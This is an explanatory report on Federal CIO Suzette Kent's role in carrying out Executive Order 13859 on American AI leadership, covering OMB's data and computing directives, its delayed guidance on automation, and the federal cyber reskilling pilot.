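# Suzette Kent and Executive Order 13859 on American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence

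## What did the order require, and what fell to Kent's office?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on February 11, 2019. The order launched the American AI Initiative, the first Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its directives concern research and development (R&D). They cover the priority agencies give AI in their research budgets and the federal data and computing power they open to researchers outside government. O'Brien (2019) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*, that China and other countries had already pledged large investments in the technology.

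Suzette Kent was then the Federal Chief Information Officer (Federal CIO), the official who sets information technology policy for federal agencies. The position is in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets, management and technology. OMB was responsible for meeting several of the order's first deadlines.

### Kent and the post of Federal CIO

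Kent came to government from banking and consulting. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Intent to Appoint Suzette Kuhlow Kent* (January 26, 2018) describes her as a principal at the consulting firm EY who had earlier been a managing director at JPMorgan, a partner at Accenture and president of Carreker Corporation's consulting business. Federal Times's *White House nominates federal CIO* (2018) noted, based on her LinkedIn profile, that she had never been a chief information officer. She stayed until July 2020 and now runs an advisory business, according to *Suzette Kent*, a biography from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

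Kent's legal title was Administrator of the Office of Electronic Government. "Federal CIO" was an informal name for the job, as Representative Gerald Connolly pointed out in a House debate in the Congressional Record (2019). *Office of Electronic Government*, the law in the U.S. Code that governs the post, gives the Administrator a mostly supporting role. The Administrator "shall assist" the OMB Director, advise the Director on resources and recommend changes in government-wide strategy. She also promotes pilot projects and leads the work of the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of agency CIOs, though OMB's Deputy Director for Management chairs it. She and other OMB offices, particularly the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, share oversight of areas that include technology investment, information security, privacy and public access to government information.

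The Director of OMB has the power to compel an agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, the Director tells agency heads how to plan and evaluate their technology investments. To enforce this, the Director can recommend a smaller technology budget for an agency, cut its apportionments (the portions in which OMB releases funds Congress has appropriated), or pick an outside agent to handle its technology contracts. A Federal CIO could therefore draft policy, bring agencies together and argue with them, but needed the Director's authority to compel an agency head to act.

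Members of Congress thought this arrangement was too weak. On January 15, 2019, four weeks before Trump signed the order, the House passed a bill to write the title of Federal CIO into law and have the CIO report directly to the OMB Director. The post then reported to the Deputy Director, according to the summary in LegiScan's *Federal CIO Authorization Act of 2019* (2019). The bill's sponsor, Representative Will Hurd, told the House that the Federal CIO "must have the statutory and organizational authority to succeed".

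### OMB, OSTP and the Select Committee

A separate White House office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across agencies. Coordination takes substantial work because no single ministry funds research in the United States. The National Science Foundation, the Energy Department, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and many others each run their own programs. The Cabinet-level National Science and Technology Council is meant to coordinate them, and the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence is one of its panels.

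The National Science and Technology Council's *Charter of the NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* names OSTP, the National Science Foundation and DARPA as the committee's joint chairs. Kent's office, the Office of the Federal CIO, had one of OMB's two seats but was not a chair. The charter also directs the committee to find ways to improve federal datasets for AI and to open data and computing to researchers outside government, which is close to what the order later required of OMB.

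The committee was created well before the order. Michael Kratsios, then deputy U.S. chief technology officer, announced it on May 10, 2018, as Vanian (2018) reported that day in *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force*. At its first meeting, in June, members set up two subcommittees, according to Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018). At the second, on November 30, they continued discussing how researchers might make better use of federal data and computing, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A later White House page, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, dates the committee's creation to June 2018, the month of its first meeting. A late 2019 press report on the website of Georgetown University's Center for Security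 and Emerging Technology (CSET) mistakenly credits the order with creating the committee. In a March 2019 talk covered by MeriTalk, Kent listed the executive order and the formation of the committee as separate signs of support for AI.

The order made the existing Select Committee the coordinator of the American AI Initiative and let the committee's co-chairs decide which agencies had to carry out the initiative.

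### Kent on AI before the order

Kent had been making the case for AI in public for some months. At an Nvidia conference on October 24, 2018, she called AI "a priority of this entire administration", according to Nextgov's *Federal CIO*. She said agencies were already using it in health care, agriculture, defense, space and other areas. She thought government could also borrow some practices from companies, which used AI to check compliance with contracts, analyze risk and detect fraud, though this might require changes in policy.

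Kent's main concern was data. In the short term, her office was looking at common data classifications across government so that people could understand what agencies published. It was also looking at keeping that data secure and available while defining its responsible use. Kent said AI without the right investment in data was "like having the fastest plane in the world and no fuel". Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Suzette Kent* reports her saying at an earlier data conference that government could not use data it did not understand.

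Kent also called the federal government the country's largest employer and said that AI would change the nature of work, so the country had to reexamine how it prepared workers. She pointed the audience to a report on AI by Hurd and Representative Robin Kelly, which included recommendations for legislation. The February 2019 order also addressed data and the workforce, but mostly for the benefit of people outside the agencies.

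### The text of the order

The text, which the Federal Register printed as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), opens with five principles. The United States must:

- drive technological breakthroughs in AI across government, industry and academia;
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI;
- train workers to develop and apply AI;
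- foster public trust and protect civil liberties, privacy and American values;
- promote an international environment that opens markets to American AI companies, while keeping critical technology from rivals.

The order sets six objectives for the implementing agencies. They are to promote sustained investment in AI R&D, enhance access to federal data, models and computing resources, reduce barriers to the use of AI, ensure sound technical standards, train researchers and users, and carry out a plan to protect the American advantage. The White House's *Accelerating America’s Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the day of signing, instead lists five areas of emphasis. The DOE Office of Science's *Overview of the American AI Initiative* (2019), a set of slides from March, lists six.

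Section 9 oddly defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI" and lists kinds of investment, from core research to datasets and standards. Agencies can use this definition to decide which spending to count, but not to decide whether a given piece of software is AI.

The duties themselves are in sections 4 to 8.

**Research budgets (section 4).** Agencies that perform or fund R&D must consider AI a research priority, "as appropriate" to their missions, when they plan for fiscal year 2020 and later years. They must budget an amount that suits this priority, but the order sets no figure. Each year they report their plans to the directors of OMB and OSTP. Within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, they must also identify the programs the priority applies to and estimate their spending on each.

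**Data and computing (section 5).** All agencies must review their data and models for ways to give AI researchers outside the federal government more access, while protecting safety, security, privacy and confidentiality. In particular, they must improve their data inventories, the catalogues of the datasets they hold, so that others can find and use the data. When an agency considers releasing a dataset, it must identify obstacles such as privacy risks to the people in it, the danger of combining it with other data, or a format that machines cannot read. Six agencies, including the Energy Department and NASA, must also give AI priority on their high-performance computers.

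**Regulation and standards (section 6).** The OMB Director must publish a draft memorandum for comment, then issue a final version to guide agencies in regulating AI in the private sector. Agencies with regulatory powers then have 180 days to submit plans that fit the memorandum. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, must plan the government's role in developing technical standards.

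**Workforce (section 7).** Agencies that give educational grants must consider AI a priority in existing fellowship and service programs, with preference for American citizens where the law allows. Section 2 also mentions training "Federal workers", but section 7 does not specifically require agencies to retrain current government employees, the group Kent had singled out in October.

**Protection of technology (section 8).** The president's national security adviser must organize an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI from competitors and hostile nations. The plan may be classified.

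### Deadlines and responsible bodies

Nine duties had deadlines counted from the date of signing. The last column of the table compares each OMB duty with the field the law assigns to the Federal CIO.

| Duty | Responsible body | Deadline | OMB duty? | In the Federal CIO's field? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a notice inviting requests for better access to, or quality of, federal data and models | OMB Director | May 12, 2019 (90 days) | Yes | Yes |
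| Investigate barriers to access and limits on data quality | OMB, with the Select Committee | May 12, 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommend AI education and workforce measures to the council's STEM education committee | Select Committee | May 12, 2019 | No | – |
| Update guidance on data inventories and source code inventories | OMB, including through its interagency councils and the Select Committee | June 11, 2019 (120 days) | Yes | Yes |
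| Give the president an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI | National security adviser, with the OSTP Director | June 11, 2019 | No | – |
| Consider ways to improve the priority data that AI researchers identify | Agencies | August 10, 2019 (180 days) | No | – |
| Report to the president on cloud computing for federally funded AI R&D | Select Committee, with the General Services Administration | August 10, 2019 | No | – |
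| Issue a memorandum on regulating AI | OMB Director, with OSTP and two White House policy councils | August 10, 2019 | Yes | Mostly no |
| Issue a plan for federal work on technical standards | Commerce Department, through NIST | August 10, 2019 | No | – |

So OMB had four of the nine duties, and three of those were about data. Those three fit Kent's post because its legal responsibilities include access to government information and the dissemination of it. The fourth, the memorandum on regulation, fits poorly because the law on the Federal CIO covers the government's own information and technology, not rules for private industry.

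This sorting is an inference from the law on Kent's post. The order assigns duties to the OMB Director or to OMB as a whole, and never mentions the Federal CIO. Two provisions come closest to Kent's role. The guidance on inventories was to go through OMB's "interagency councils", and Kent led the work of the CIO Council. Section 5 also directs agencies to follow an existing management goal, "Leveraging Data as a Strategic Asset", which produced the Federal Data Strategy, OMB's government-wide plan for managing and sharing data. The strategy's website lists Kent as one of the goal's five leads, along with OSTP Director Kelvin Droegemeier and officials from OMB's regulatory office, the Commerce Department and the Small Business Administration.

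The data duties were also narrower than Kent's own interest in AI. They were meant to help "the greater non-Federal AI research community", so a university laboratory or a company stood to gain more from them than an agency that wanted to detect fraud. On modernizing the government's own technology, section 5 only requires the Select Committee to offer expertise to the American Technology Council, another White House body. The March slides list "Leverage AI for Government Services" as an aim of the administration's wider AI policy, but do not include it in their summary of the order. The law firm Mayer Brown observed in *President Trump Launches AI Strategy for Federal Government* (2019) that the order also did not change how agencies buy AI.

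The order also came with no money. Agencies were to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard clause in executive orders that mattered here because so much of the work was new. Mayer Brown pointed out that the order did not increase any agency's budget for AI research, and the law firm Wiley, in *New Executive Order Drives Federal AI Strategy* (2019), read the research section as an instruction to allocate existing resources. According to O'Brien, the administration gave no funding details when Trump signed the order and left the money to Congress. An agency that had to clean up its data inventory for outside researchers would need to pay for the work from existing funds or ask Congress for more. The order did tell agencies to identify the "resource implications" of improving priority data, but the deadline was August 10, two months after OMB's new inventory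 guidance was due.

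## How did OMB carry out the directives on data and computing?

### The request for information

On July 10, 2019, OMB published a request for information (RFI), a notice in which an agency asks for comments before it decides what to do. OMB asked which federal data and models would help AI research more if they were better or easier to get. It published the notice about two months after the order's deadline of May 12. Russell Vought, OMB's acting director, signed it.

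In the notice, *Identifying Priority Access or Quality Improvements for Federal Data and Models* (2019), OMB acknowledged that the datasets already on Data.gov, the government's public data catalogue, might not suit AI research. It asked people which data they wanted to use from each of these groups:

- data that anyone may use but that has technical problems, such as files that are too big to download or poorly formatted;
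- data that people can use only under certain restrictions;
- data that the public cannot get at all.

In each case, OMB asked what research would move faster with better access. For closed data, it also asked which agency held the data and whether anyone had tried to open it.

OMB also asked about quality, including how much documentation, provenance (the record of where data came from) and metadata (the standard description attached to a dataset) mattered to AI researchers. It asked which models agencies should work on first, and what federal contracts and grants that pay for new data should require about ownership and sharing.

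One of OMB's questions was which research would benefit most from pre-trained models. A research group can take a model that someone else has trained on a very large dataset and adapt it to a new task with much less data, a practice called transfer learning. OMB gave the example of ResNet, an image-recognition network, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures.

The White House press release on the request, reprinted in *RFI Released to Improve Federal Data and Models for Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Wright, 2019), quotes Michael Kratsios of OSTP but not Kent. Kratsios called opening federal data and models "critical to drive top-notch AI research" and added that the administration also took privacy and civil liberties seriously.

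Because OMB published two months late, agencies had only one day to study the comments before their own deadline. Commenters had 30 days, until August 9, and the order gave agencies until August 10 to consider ways to improve the data that AI researchers had identified as priorities. If OMB had published on time with the same comment period, agencies would have had about two months to study the comments.

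OMB may have extended the comment period. The American Statistical Association's response, *The Value Proposition for Statistics, as a Discipline and Practice* (2019), is dated August 9, and its heading gives the request's title followed by "Extension of Comment Period." No notice of an extension has turned up in the Federal Register, so the length of any extension is unclear.

The association named no datasets in its response, so it did little to help OMB choose them. It mostly asked the government to recognize statisticians in its AI research plan, put them on the relevant committees and fund their work. Its most relevant point was that statisticians had spent decades on problems that AI researchers were now taking up, such as learning from small samples and establishing causes.

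The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, addressed the request more directly in *Comments to OMB on Federal Data and Models for AI R&D* (2019). It asked OMB to set up a permanent channel for companies, universities and others to identify the most valuable models for agencies to publish or improve. This criticism of a one-time request is reasonable, since researchers' needs change and a 30-day notice only records what people wanted that summer. But a permanent channel would not solve the privacy problem, because agencies have good reasons to restrict some of the data that outsiders want most.

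### Kent's account of the data problem

Kent had described similar problems on March 4, 2019, at a conference held by the software company ServiceNow. She said her office had spent 2018 updating policies that hindered agencies and would spend 2019 on the Federal Data Strategy. Bur, in Federal Times, quoted her as saying that automated technologies required "high-quality data" and mechanisms for sharing it.

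Kent was more specific on March 27, at an event hosted by AFCEA, an association for people who work in defense and government technology. She said of Data.gov that "a lot of datasets may not be usable", according to Nextgov's *Kent previews next steps for AI and data policy*. She also called making data available, particularly between agencies, a "very timely process", evidently meaning a slow one. She said the coming strategy would address this and give priority to datasets that mattered for the economy, national security and research.

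Unusable datasets on Data.gov are a problem for outside researchers, whom section 5 of the order was meant to help. Section 5 does not deal directly with the other complaint, slow sharing between agencies, which affects users inside government.

At the same event, Kent described data, policy and building capabilities across agencies as the foundations of AI in government. GovCIO Media's *Leaders Tackle the Current Federal State of AI* reported that she considered data the toughest of these in terms of the investment it needed. The order, however, provided no new money for that investment.

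In an October interview with Federal News Network, which ExecutiveGov summarized, Kent said the strategy's first plan would concentrate on data for AI R&D, financial management and geospatial work (which uses data tied to places on a map). She said agencies would be "building the muscles" before they applied some of the same practices to more sensitive data.

At an Nvidia conference in November, Kent said companies had specifically asked for health care data and data for autonomous vehicles, according to the press report on CSET's website. Health records are among the most sensitive data the government holds, so an agency that followed Kent's sequence would have reached much of what companies wanted only later.

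According to the same report, Kent said that the final plan would reflect more than 600 public comments on a draft from June 2019. Those comments were on the Federal Data Strategy, not the RFI. OMB counted 601 written submissions on the strategy between June 2018 and August 2019, so the figure also includes comments on more than the June draft. It is unclear how many people answered the RFI.

### The Federal Data Strategy and its AI action

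OMB issued the Federal Data Strategy in June 2019. It covers ten years and contains 10 principles and 40 practices. The practices are general, such as "Inventory Data Assets" or "Prepare to Share". Each year, an action plan is supposed to turn some of them into tasks with dates.

The first action plan was also late. OMB published a draft in June and expected to finish it in August, according to SPARC (2019), a group that campaigns for open access to research. In October, Kent expected it in November. OMB announced the final version on December 23, in *Administration Releases Federal Data Strategy 2020 Action Plan* (2019).

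OMB's *Federal Data Strategy 2020 Action Plan* contains 20 actions. Action 8, "Improve Data and Model Resources for AI Research and Development", covers the order's main data duties. OMB was responsible for two of its three milestones, in consultation with the council of agency chief data officers and a subcommittee on machine learning and AI under the Select Committee. The table compares the milestones with the order's deadlines.

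| Milestone in Action 8 | Responsible | Date in the plan | Related deadline in the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify barriers to access and limits on quality | OMB | February 29, 2020 | May 12, 2019 |
| Provide technical formats for inventories | OMB | December 31, 2020 | June 11, 2019 |
| Run a pilot to demonstrate better access to data useful for AI | Agencies' chief data officers | December 31, 2020 | None |

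The plan postponed the work on barriers by more than nine months and at least part of the work on inventories by more than eighteen. Kent left in July 2020, before the second and third milestones were due.

The first milestone was also easy to meet. OMB measured success by "Completion of RFI", and it had published the RFI five months before it released the plan. Counting the datasets that agencies had opened or repaired would have been a better test of whether researchers had benefited.

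In February 2020, OSTP listed barriers in its report on the initiative's first year, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). The list includes the format, quality and scale of data, the difficulty of finding and using it, and problems in how models are trained and validated. It also includes provenance, privacy, security and intellectual property. The categories are broad, and the order had already named several of them. OSTP did not rank the barriers or list the datasets that commenters had asked for.

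OSTP gave one concrete example of work on a dataset. The National Science Foundation and the Federal Highway Administration were researching privacy techniques that would let people use data from the Strategic Highway Research Project remotely. This approach lets an agency keep control of sensitive data while giving researchers protected access. It could suit some of the health and vehicle data that industry wanted, though the work was still at the research stage in early 2020.

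Money was a problem here too. OMB wrote in the plan that many of the projects it called "Shared Solution Actions" had received funds through the management goal behind the strategy. Action 8 was in a different category, and OMB mentioned no funds for it. Instead, guidance was supposed to help agencies weigh the effort of improving a dataset against their resources and then justify a request for more.

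In April, OMB reported in *Agencies Make Progress on the Federal Data Strategy 2020 Action Plan* (2020) that agencies had completed seven of the plan's early milestones by March 31 and three more were underway. It is unclear whether the February AI milestone was among the seven.

### The guidance on inventories

The order gave OMB until June 11, 2019, to update its guidance on data inventories and on source code inventories, which list an agency's software. It is unclear whether OMB ever completed the update. In the action plan, OMB writes in the present tense that the guidance helps agencies decide which data and models to improve first, but gives no title, number or date for it. OSTP's first-year report doesn't mention new guidance either, although it covers the RFI and the Federal Data Strategy in the same pages. OMB had not finished the technical side by the end of 2019, because the plan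 gave it until December 2020 to provide the formats.

The deadlines for agencies also suggest that OMB's own work was unfinished. In March 2020, all agencies had until June 30 to bring their inventories into line with standard metadata, according to COPAFS's *President's Management Agenda* (2020), a set of slides about the plan. OMB then amended the plan during the COVID-19 pandemic, moving the deadline to 90 days after it and the General Services Administration issued guidance on the metadata, so the guidance was not yet out. OMB also told agencies to prioritize data for the pandemic response when they updated their inventories.

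Agencies could also put off their required open data plans until OMB issued separate guidance on how to write them. In these plans, agencies had to explain how they would share priority data, including data for AI R&D.

The order would not be the only cause of any improvement in agencies' data inventories after 2019. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which became law a month before Trump signed the order, also required agencies to build better inventories. OMB designed the action plan to carry out both the act and the order.

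### Supercomputer time

OMB had no specific duty on computing. Section 5 of Executive Order 13859 required six agencies to favor AI on their high-performance computers: the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Energy, along with NASA and the National Science Foundation.

These machines include Summit and Sierra at Energy Department laboratories, and Stampede2 and Frontera, which the National Science Foundation funds on university campuses. Researchers compete for time on them. The order told agencies to give AI projects more of the time they assign at their own discretion or hold in reserve, or to use "any other appropriate mechanisms". An agency could therefore comply without taking time from projects that already had it.

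The directive applied only "to the extent appropriate". It set no deadline or share of computing time for AI, and did not require agencies to report how many hours AI projects received.

OSTP wrote in February 2020 that agencies were giving AI priority on their computers. It gave one example, an Energy Department partnership with the National Cancer Institute that made the world's largest supercomputers available for building AI tools for cancer. But OSTP did not say when the partnership began, and it gave no figures for computing time before or after the order. The example shows that AI researchers were using federal supercomputers, but it is weak evidence that the order got them more time.

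### The report on cloud computing

The Select Committee's report on cloud computing, in which users rent computing power over the internet, was due on August 10, 2019. It appeared on November 17, 2020, about 15 months late, with a cover letter from Kratsios.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020) deals only with commercial cloud services. A laboratory can rent these much faster than it can buy and install its own machines, and it can rent more when a project grows. But researchers reached the cloud by many different routes, the systems worked differently from one company to the next, and there was too little training. The committee made four recommendations:

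1. Agencies should run pilot projects on the use of commercial clouds for AI research and share what they learn.
2. A task force should work out how to train researchers to use cloud platforms.
3. Another should study identity management and single sign-on, so that researchers can move between services more easily.
4. Another should publish best practices that let AI software run on different companies' clouds without changes for each one.

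Most of this work was preparatory. Seven agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, already had pilots of the kind the committee recommended. Single sign-on and portable software save time for researchers who already have access to a cloud, but do little for a university group that cannot pay for one. The National Science Foundation's pilot addressed that problem more directly. The foundation had funded an organization to help allocate cloud resources to foundation-supported computer science projects and to train the people who used them. The committee thought the pilots could also inform a possible "National Research Cloud" for AI research and education.

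The delay left little time to act on the advice. The committee wanted the three task forces in place within 90 days, by mid-February 2021, about four weeks after Trump's first term ended. Some work continued under President Biden. In July 2022 the National Science and Technology Council (2022) published lessons from agencies' efforts to give federally funded AI researchers better access to the cloud, and presented these efforts as a response to the 2019 order.

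Kent left government four months before the cloud report appeared, and none of its eight writers came from OMB. No statement by Kent on computing access for AI researchers was found, including in the press reports of her 2019 remarks on data described above. This may be because the order gave the computing work to other agencies and the Select Committee.

### Access in 2026

A 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, still listed the order among the sources of federal AI requirements. Even so, public access to federal data has worsened in some areas. During Trump's second term, dozens of datasets have vanished and the government has removed or altered hundreds of categories of data, according to FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the 'Lorax' approach* (2026), which draws on a tracker from the Federation of American Scientists. Denice Ross,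 a former U.S. chief data scientist who leads the federation's data policy work, said the loss of staff and expertise might be the hardest damage to repair. As of October 2026, the government was still carrying out the OPEN Government Data Act, the 2019 law behind much of its current system for managing data.

The main new computing effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. CIO Dive reported that it calls for a single platform combining high-performance computing, AI tools and secure access to federal scientific datasets. The 2019 order left each agency to open its own data and allocate its own computing time.

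## What did Kent want agencies and their workers to do with AI?

Kent wanted agencies to open data to outside researchers and to use AI in their own work. In 2019 talks, she told agencies to begin with small projects, promised a policy to guide them, and predicted that automation would move federal employees to better work.

Kent used "AI" and "automation" loosely, often including robotic process automation (RPA), software that performs repetitive office tasks by fixed rules. At NASA, for example, an RPA program creates procurement requests without a human operator, according to the CIO Council's white paper *Robotic Process Automation in Federal Agencies*. The council considered RPA a first step toward AI because it is easy to set up and runs on an agency's existing systems.

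### Starting with pilots

At the AFCEA event on March 27, 2019, Kent said agencies moved "much more quickly through the maturity cycle" when they ran pilots, Nextgov reported. Her main example was the finance office of the General Services Administration (GSA), which had automated manual work to free its staff for more important tasks. She also mentioned short projects on data and AI at the Department of Health and Human Services, which she hoped would eventually help first responders and health care. But she expected the wider change to take years, and GovCIO Media quoted her as calling it "a long term marathon" that required investment in education across generations.

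In May, Kent told reporters that agencies were excited about RPA because it was fairly cheap, teams learned it quickly, and it "creates its own audit trail", according to Nextgov's *Federal CIO Says OMB is ‘Working Aggressively’ on Automation Policy* (2019). An audit trail lets an agency check afterwards what the software did.

By June 25, Kent had simplified the advice. "Our goal is to get agencies just to start," she told a conference on AI in government, according to FedScoop's *U.S. CIO Kent wants agencies ‘just to start’ using AI, emerging tech*. Many agencies were still struggling to replace outdated technology, so a modest first step was realistic.

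Agencies did start, at least with the simplest tools. In November 2020, a few months after Kent left, the Federal RPA Community of Practice's *State of Federal RPA* (2020) described robotic process automation (RPA) as widespread, with several agencies using it at scale. However, agencies learn little about harder projects from an RPA pilot because, as the CIO Council pointed out, RPA assumes that the underlying process stays as it is. The council also warned that too many bots could create security risks and duplicate work.

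### The hard work in the middle

Kent made her most developed argument about AI adoption on July 25, 2019, at an event held by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government. Mitchell (2019) reported in WorkScoop's *Toughest challenges in federal AI adoption will be in ‘middle’ layer* that Kent saw most agencies automating simple manual tasks and some jumping ahead to complicated applications. She saw slower progress in between, where agencies use AI to change a business process or the way they deliver a service.

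Kent's reason was that such changes "cross many silos". An agency can automate data entry without changing the work around it. But if it changes how it handles benefit applications, it may need to collect different data, check that regulations allow the new use, retrain many employees and change how applicants deal with the agency. These tasks may belong to different offices, and the technology team can't do them alone.

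She also thought decisions about people needed a different kind of explanation. Using AI to look for fraud was "pretty explainable", she said, because the agency knew how a transaction was supposed to go. A complex decision that drew on many datasets was harder to explain, and the right explanation depended on the audience. An explanation that satisfied scientists would not help someone understand why the government had chosen a person to receive a food benefit. Kent concluded that technical teams would need better communication skills.

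The food-benefit example is a good one because an applicant needs to know which facts about them mattered and whether the agency had those facts right, and they can't learn either from a description of the model's design. But communication skills aren't enough if an agency can't trace how its system reached a result, because its staff then have nothing accurate to communicate. Kent was probably also too relaxed about fraud detection. Her description fits software that checks transactions against known rules, but a machine-learning system can flag someone because of a statistical pattern that is hard to put into words, and a person wrongly flagged can lose a payment.

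According to the press report on CSET's website, Kent said in November that senior officials from acquisition, IT, human resources and finance would have to collaborate across multiple agencies as agencies expanded their AI pilots, with input from a new council of chief data officers. Earlier technologies, she said, might have involved only the acquisition and IT offices, or human resources and finance.

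### The automation policy

Throughout 2019, Kent promised agencies a policy on the government's own use of automated technology, including AI. This was separate from the order's memorandum on regulating private-sector AI. The earliest sign of Kent's policy is from December 2018, when she told agencies to expect "macro-level" guidelines, according to i360Gov's *Federal CIO Previews 2019 Priorities*, a summary of a Nextgov story.

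Kent gave her fullest description of OMB's new automation policy at the ServiceNow conference in March. MeriTalk's *Kent Previews New Automation Policy From OMB* reported that the policy would tell agencies when to use automation, which kinds suited which work, and how much oversight each needed. It would also prepare federal employees for jobs that required automation skills. Later that month, Kent added cybersecurity, oversight of models and data, privacy and ethics to the list, according to MeriTalk.

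The main principle was to match oversight to the consequences of a mistake. For example, a bot that copies figures between two reports would need little inspection, while a system that helps decide who gets a benefit would need much more. FedScoop's *White House’s Kent previews federal automation policy in IT modernization talk* reported that OMB would produce an "initial release" for civilian agencies. Kent suggested that the rules for simple automation could later serve as a base for more powerful technologies.

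In May Kent said OMB was "working aggressively" on the policy but gave no date. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies already had their own policies, and agencies differed in their missions and controls. OMB therefore had to decide which rules should apply everywhere and which to leave to each agency, Nextgov reported. In July Kent still described the policy as under development.

OMB does not seem to have issued it before Kent left in July 2020, though the record is incomplete:

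- In October 2019, OMB was still drafting a memo on agencies' use of AI in the workplace and asking industry for comments, according to Washington Technology's *OMB wants industry input on AI workforce guidance* (2019). OMB also owed agencies the memorandum on private-sector AI at the time, so the article may have confused the two.
- The CIO Council wrote in its white paper that OMB "is developing policy" on RPA and AI. The paper has no date, but it cites an article from October 31, 2019, so the council finished it after that.
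- In July 2020, the federal officials behind *Shifting From Low-Value to High-Value Work* (2020), an action plan, expected to send recommendations for a standard government-wide RPA policy between October and December. They were working on narrower questions, such as credentials and security approvals for bots, but evidently had no such policy yet.

No published version of Kent's policy has turned up. In December 2020, Trump set principles for agencies' own use of AI in Executive Order 13960, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). The same month, Congress gave OMB 270 days, until September 2021, to issue a memorandum on how agencies buy and use AI, under the U.S. Code's *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). OMB published draft guidance on the subject on November 1, 2023, in response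 to an executive order by President Biden, according to EPIC's *OMB Publishes Draft Guidance Implementing Procedural Requirements for Agencies* (2023).

So Kent was urging agencies to start before OMB had given them common rules. By her own principle, the lack of rules mattered little for a bot that filled in forms but much more for the work in the middle, where she thought agencies would need new ways to explain their decisions.

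### Jobs and the exchange with Hurd

In March 2019, Kent described workforce displacement from automation as a near-term problem that government had to understand to prepare for it. In June, she said AI could replace some jobs but that new ones would follow.

The administration had twice proposed a pay freeze for civilian employees and had asked for steep cuts in civilian spending. Nextgov reported in March that some critics saw these proposals, combined with automation, as an attempt to shrink the workforce. Kent addressed this concern only indirectly at the AFCEA event. She said the White House was working with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to bring in "the right talent", and that many agencies were hiring people with technical skills "pretty aggressively". The total number of federal employees could still fall despite this hiring.

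At a Bipartisan Policy Center event with Representative Will Hurd on October 16, Kent said "we know for a fact that we are creating more jobs" in data, computation and design, and "we have more gaps than we can fill", according to Washington Technology. She accepted that software would take over some roles but said few people liked copying data from one report to the next. MeriTalk reported that she also argued fear was "not the best path forward".

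Kent cited the number of vacancies as evidence, but neither outlet reports a figure from her. Hurd said Texas had about 38,000 open computing jobs. Vacancies show that employers want people with technical skills, but not that AI creates more jobs than it removes, or that a clerk whose work an agency automates could fill one of the open jobs.

Hurd supported faster adoption of AI and thought it would save taxpayers money, but he worried more than Kent about whether the government and the public could keep up. He said the next 30 years of technological change would make the last 30 "look insignificant". He wanted much more money for research, fewer regulations that hold back innovation, and better science and computing education from kindergarten onward. He also said retraining current federal workers could help narrow the jobs gap.

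MeriTalk noted that the order focused on education and training and did not address jobs that AI might make obsolete. The order's fellowships and education grants offered little to an employee in a federal finance office. The administration's main experiment for such employees had begun separately, ten weeks before Trump signed the order.

### The Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy

OMB, the CIO Council and the Education Department announced the Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy on November 30, 2018, in the CIO Council's *Administration Announces First Federal Cyber Reskilling Pilot Program*. The academy trained current federal employees as cyber defense analysts, who watch networks for attacks and investigate them. It is the best available test of Kent's belief that government could move its own workers into technical jobs, though it did not teach AI.

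| | First cohort | Second cohort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to | Employees outside IT | All federal employees |
| Applicants | 1,517 | 600 |
| Places | 30 | 20 |
| Graduation | July 2019 | September 20, 2019 (19 people) |
| Moves to cybersecurity jobs | None | About four, by the contractor's account |

Kent's deputy, Margie Graves, gave the applicant count for the first cohort and had expected "maybe" a couple of hundred applicants, according to GovCIO Media's *First Cybersecurity Reskilling Cohort Graduates*. The outlet gives two different class sizes, 25 and 30.

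GovLoop reported that 97% of the training program's first cohort passed a certification exam in security essentials at the first attempt, and 91% passed one in incident handling. Kent told reporters on August 21 that she was "thrilled", according to Nextgov's *Cyber reskilling grads grow skills* (2019). She wanted to "industrialize" the program, though she acknowledged that it cost more than agencies normally spent on training and that some had very small training budgets.

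But the graduates had trouble getting cybersecurity jobs. About two-thirds of the first applicants were in grades 12 to 15 of the General Schedule, the upper part of the pay scale for most federal office workers, while the jobs the academy trained people for were usually in lower grades. Mary Gabriel, a graduate who bought equipment for the Coast Guard, said she could not find an analyst job at her grade. A rule also required employees to spend 52 weeks at one level before moving up, according to Federal Times' *Workforce leaders hope to solve cyber reskilling challenges* (2019). "At the end, could they get hired? No," Dorothy Aronson, who co-led the CIO Council's workforce committee, said in October, though she still considered the academy a useful experiment.

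The Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects the federal civil service, explained the problem in *Issues of Merit* (2020). Most federal pay depends on the job, not the person who holds it, so a mid-career employee who becomes a beginner in a new field takes a beginner's pay. The rules temporarily protect the pay of employees moved to a lower grade during layoffs, but not the pay of those who volunteer to retrain. The military and the Foreign Service attach rank partly to the person, which makes it easier to move people without cutting their pay.

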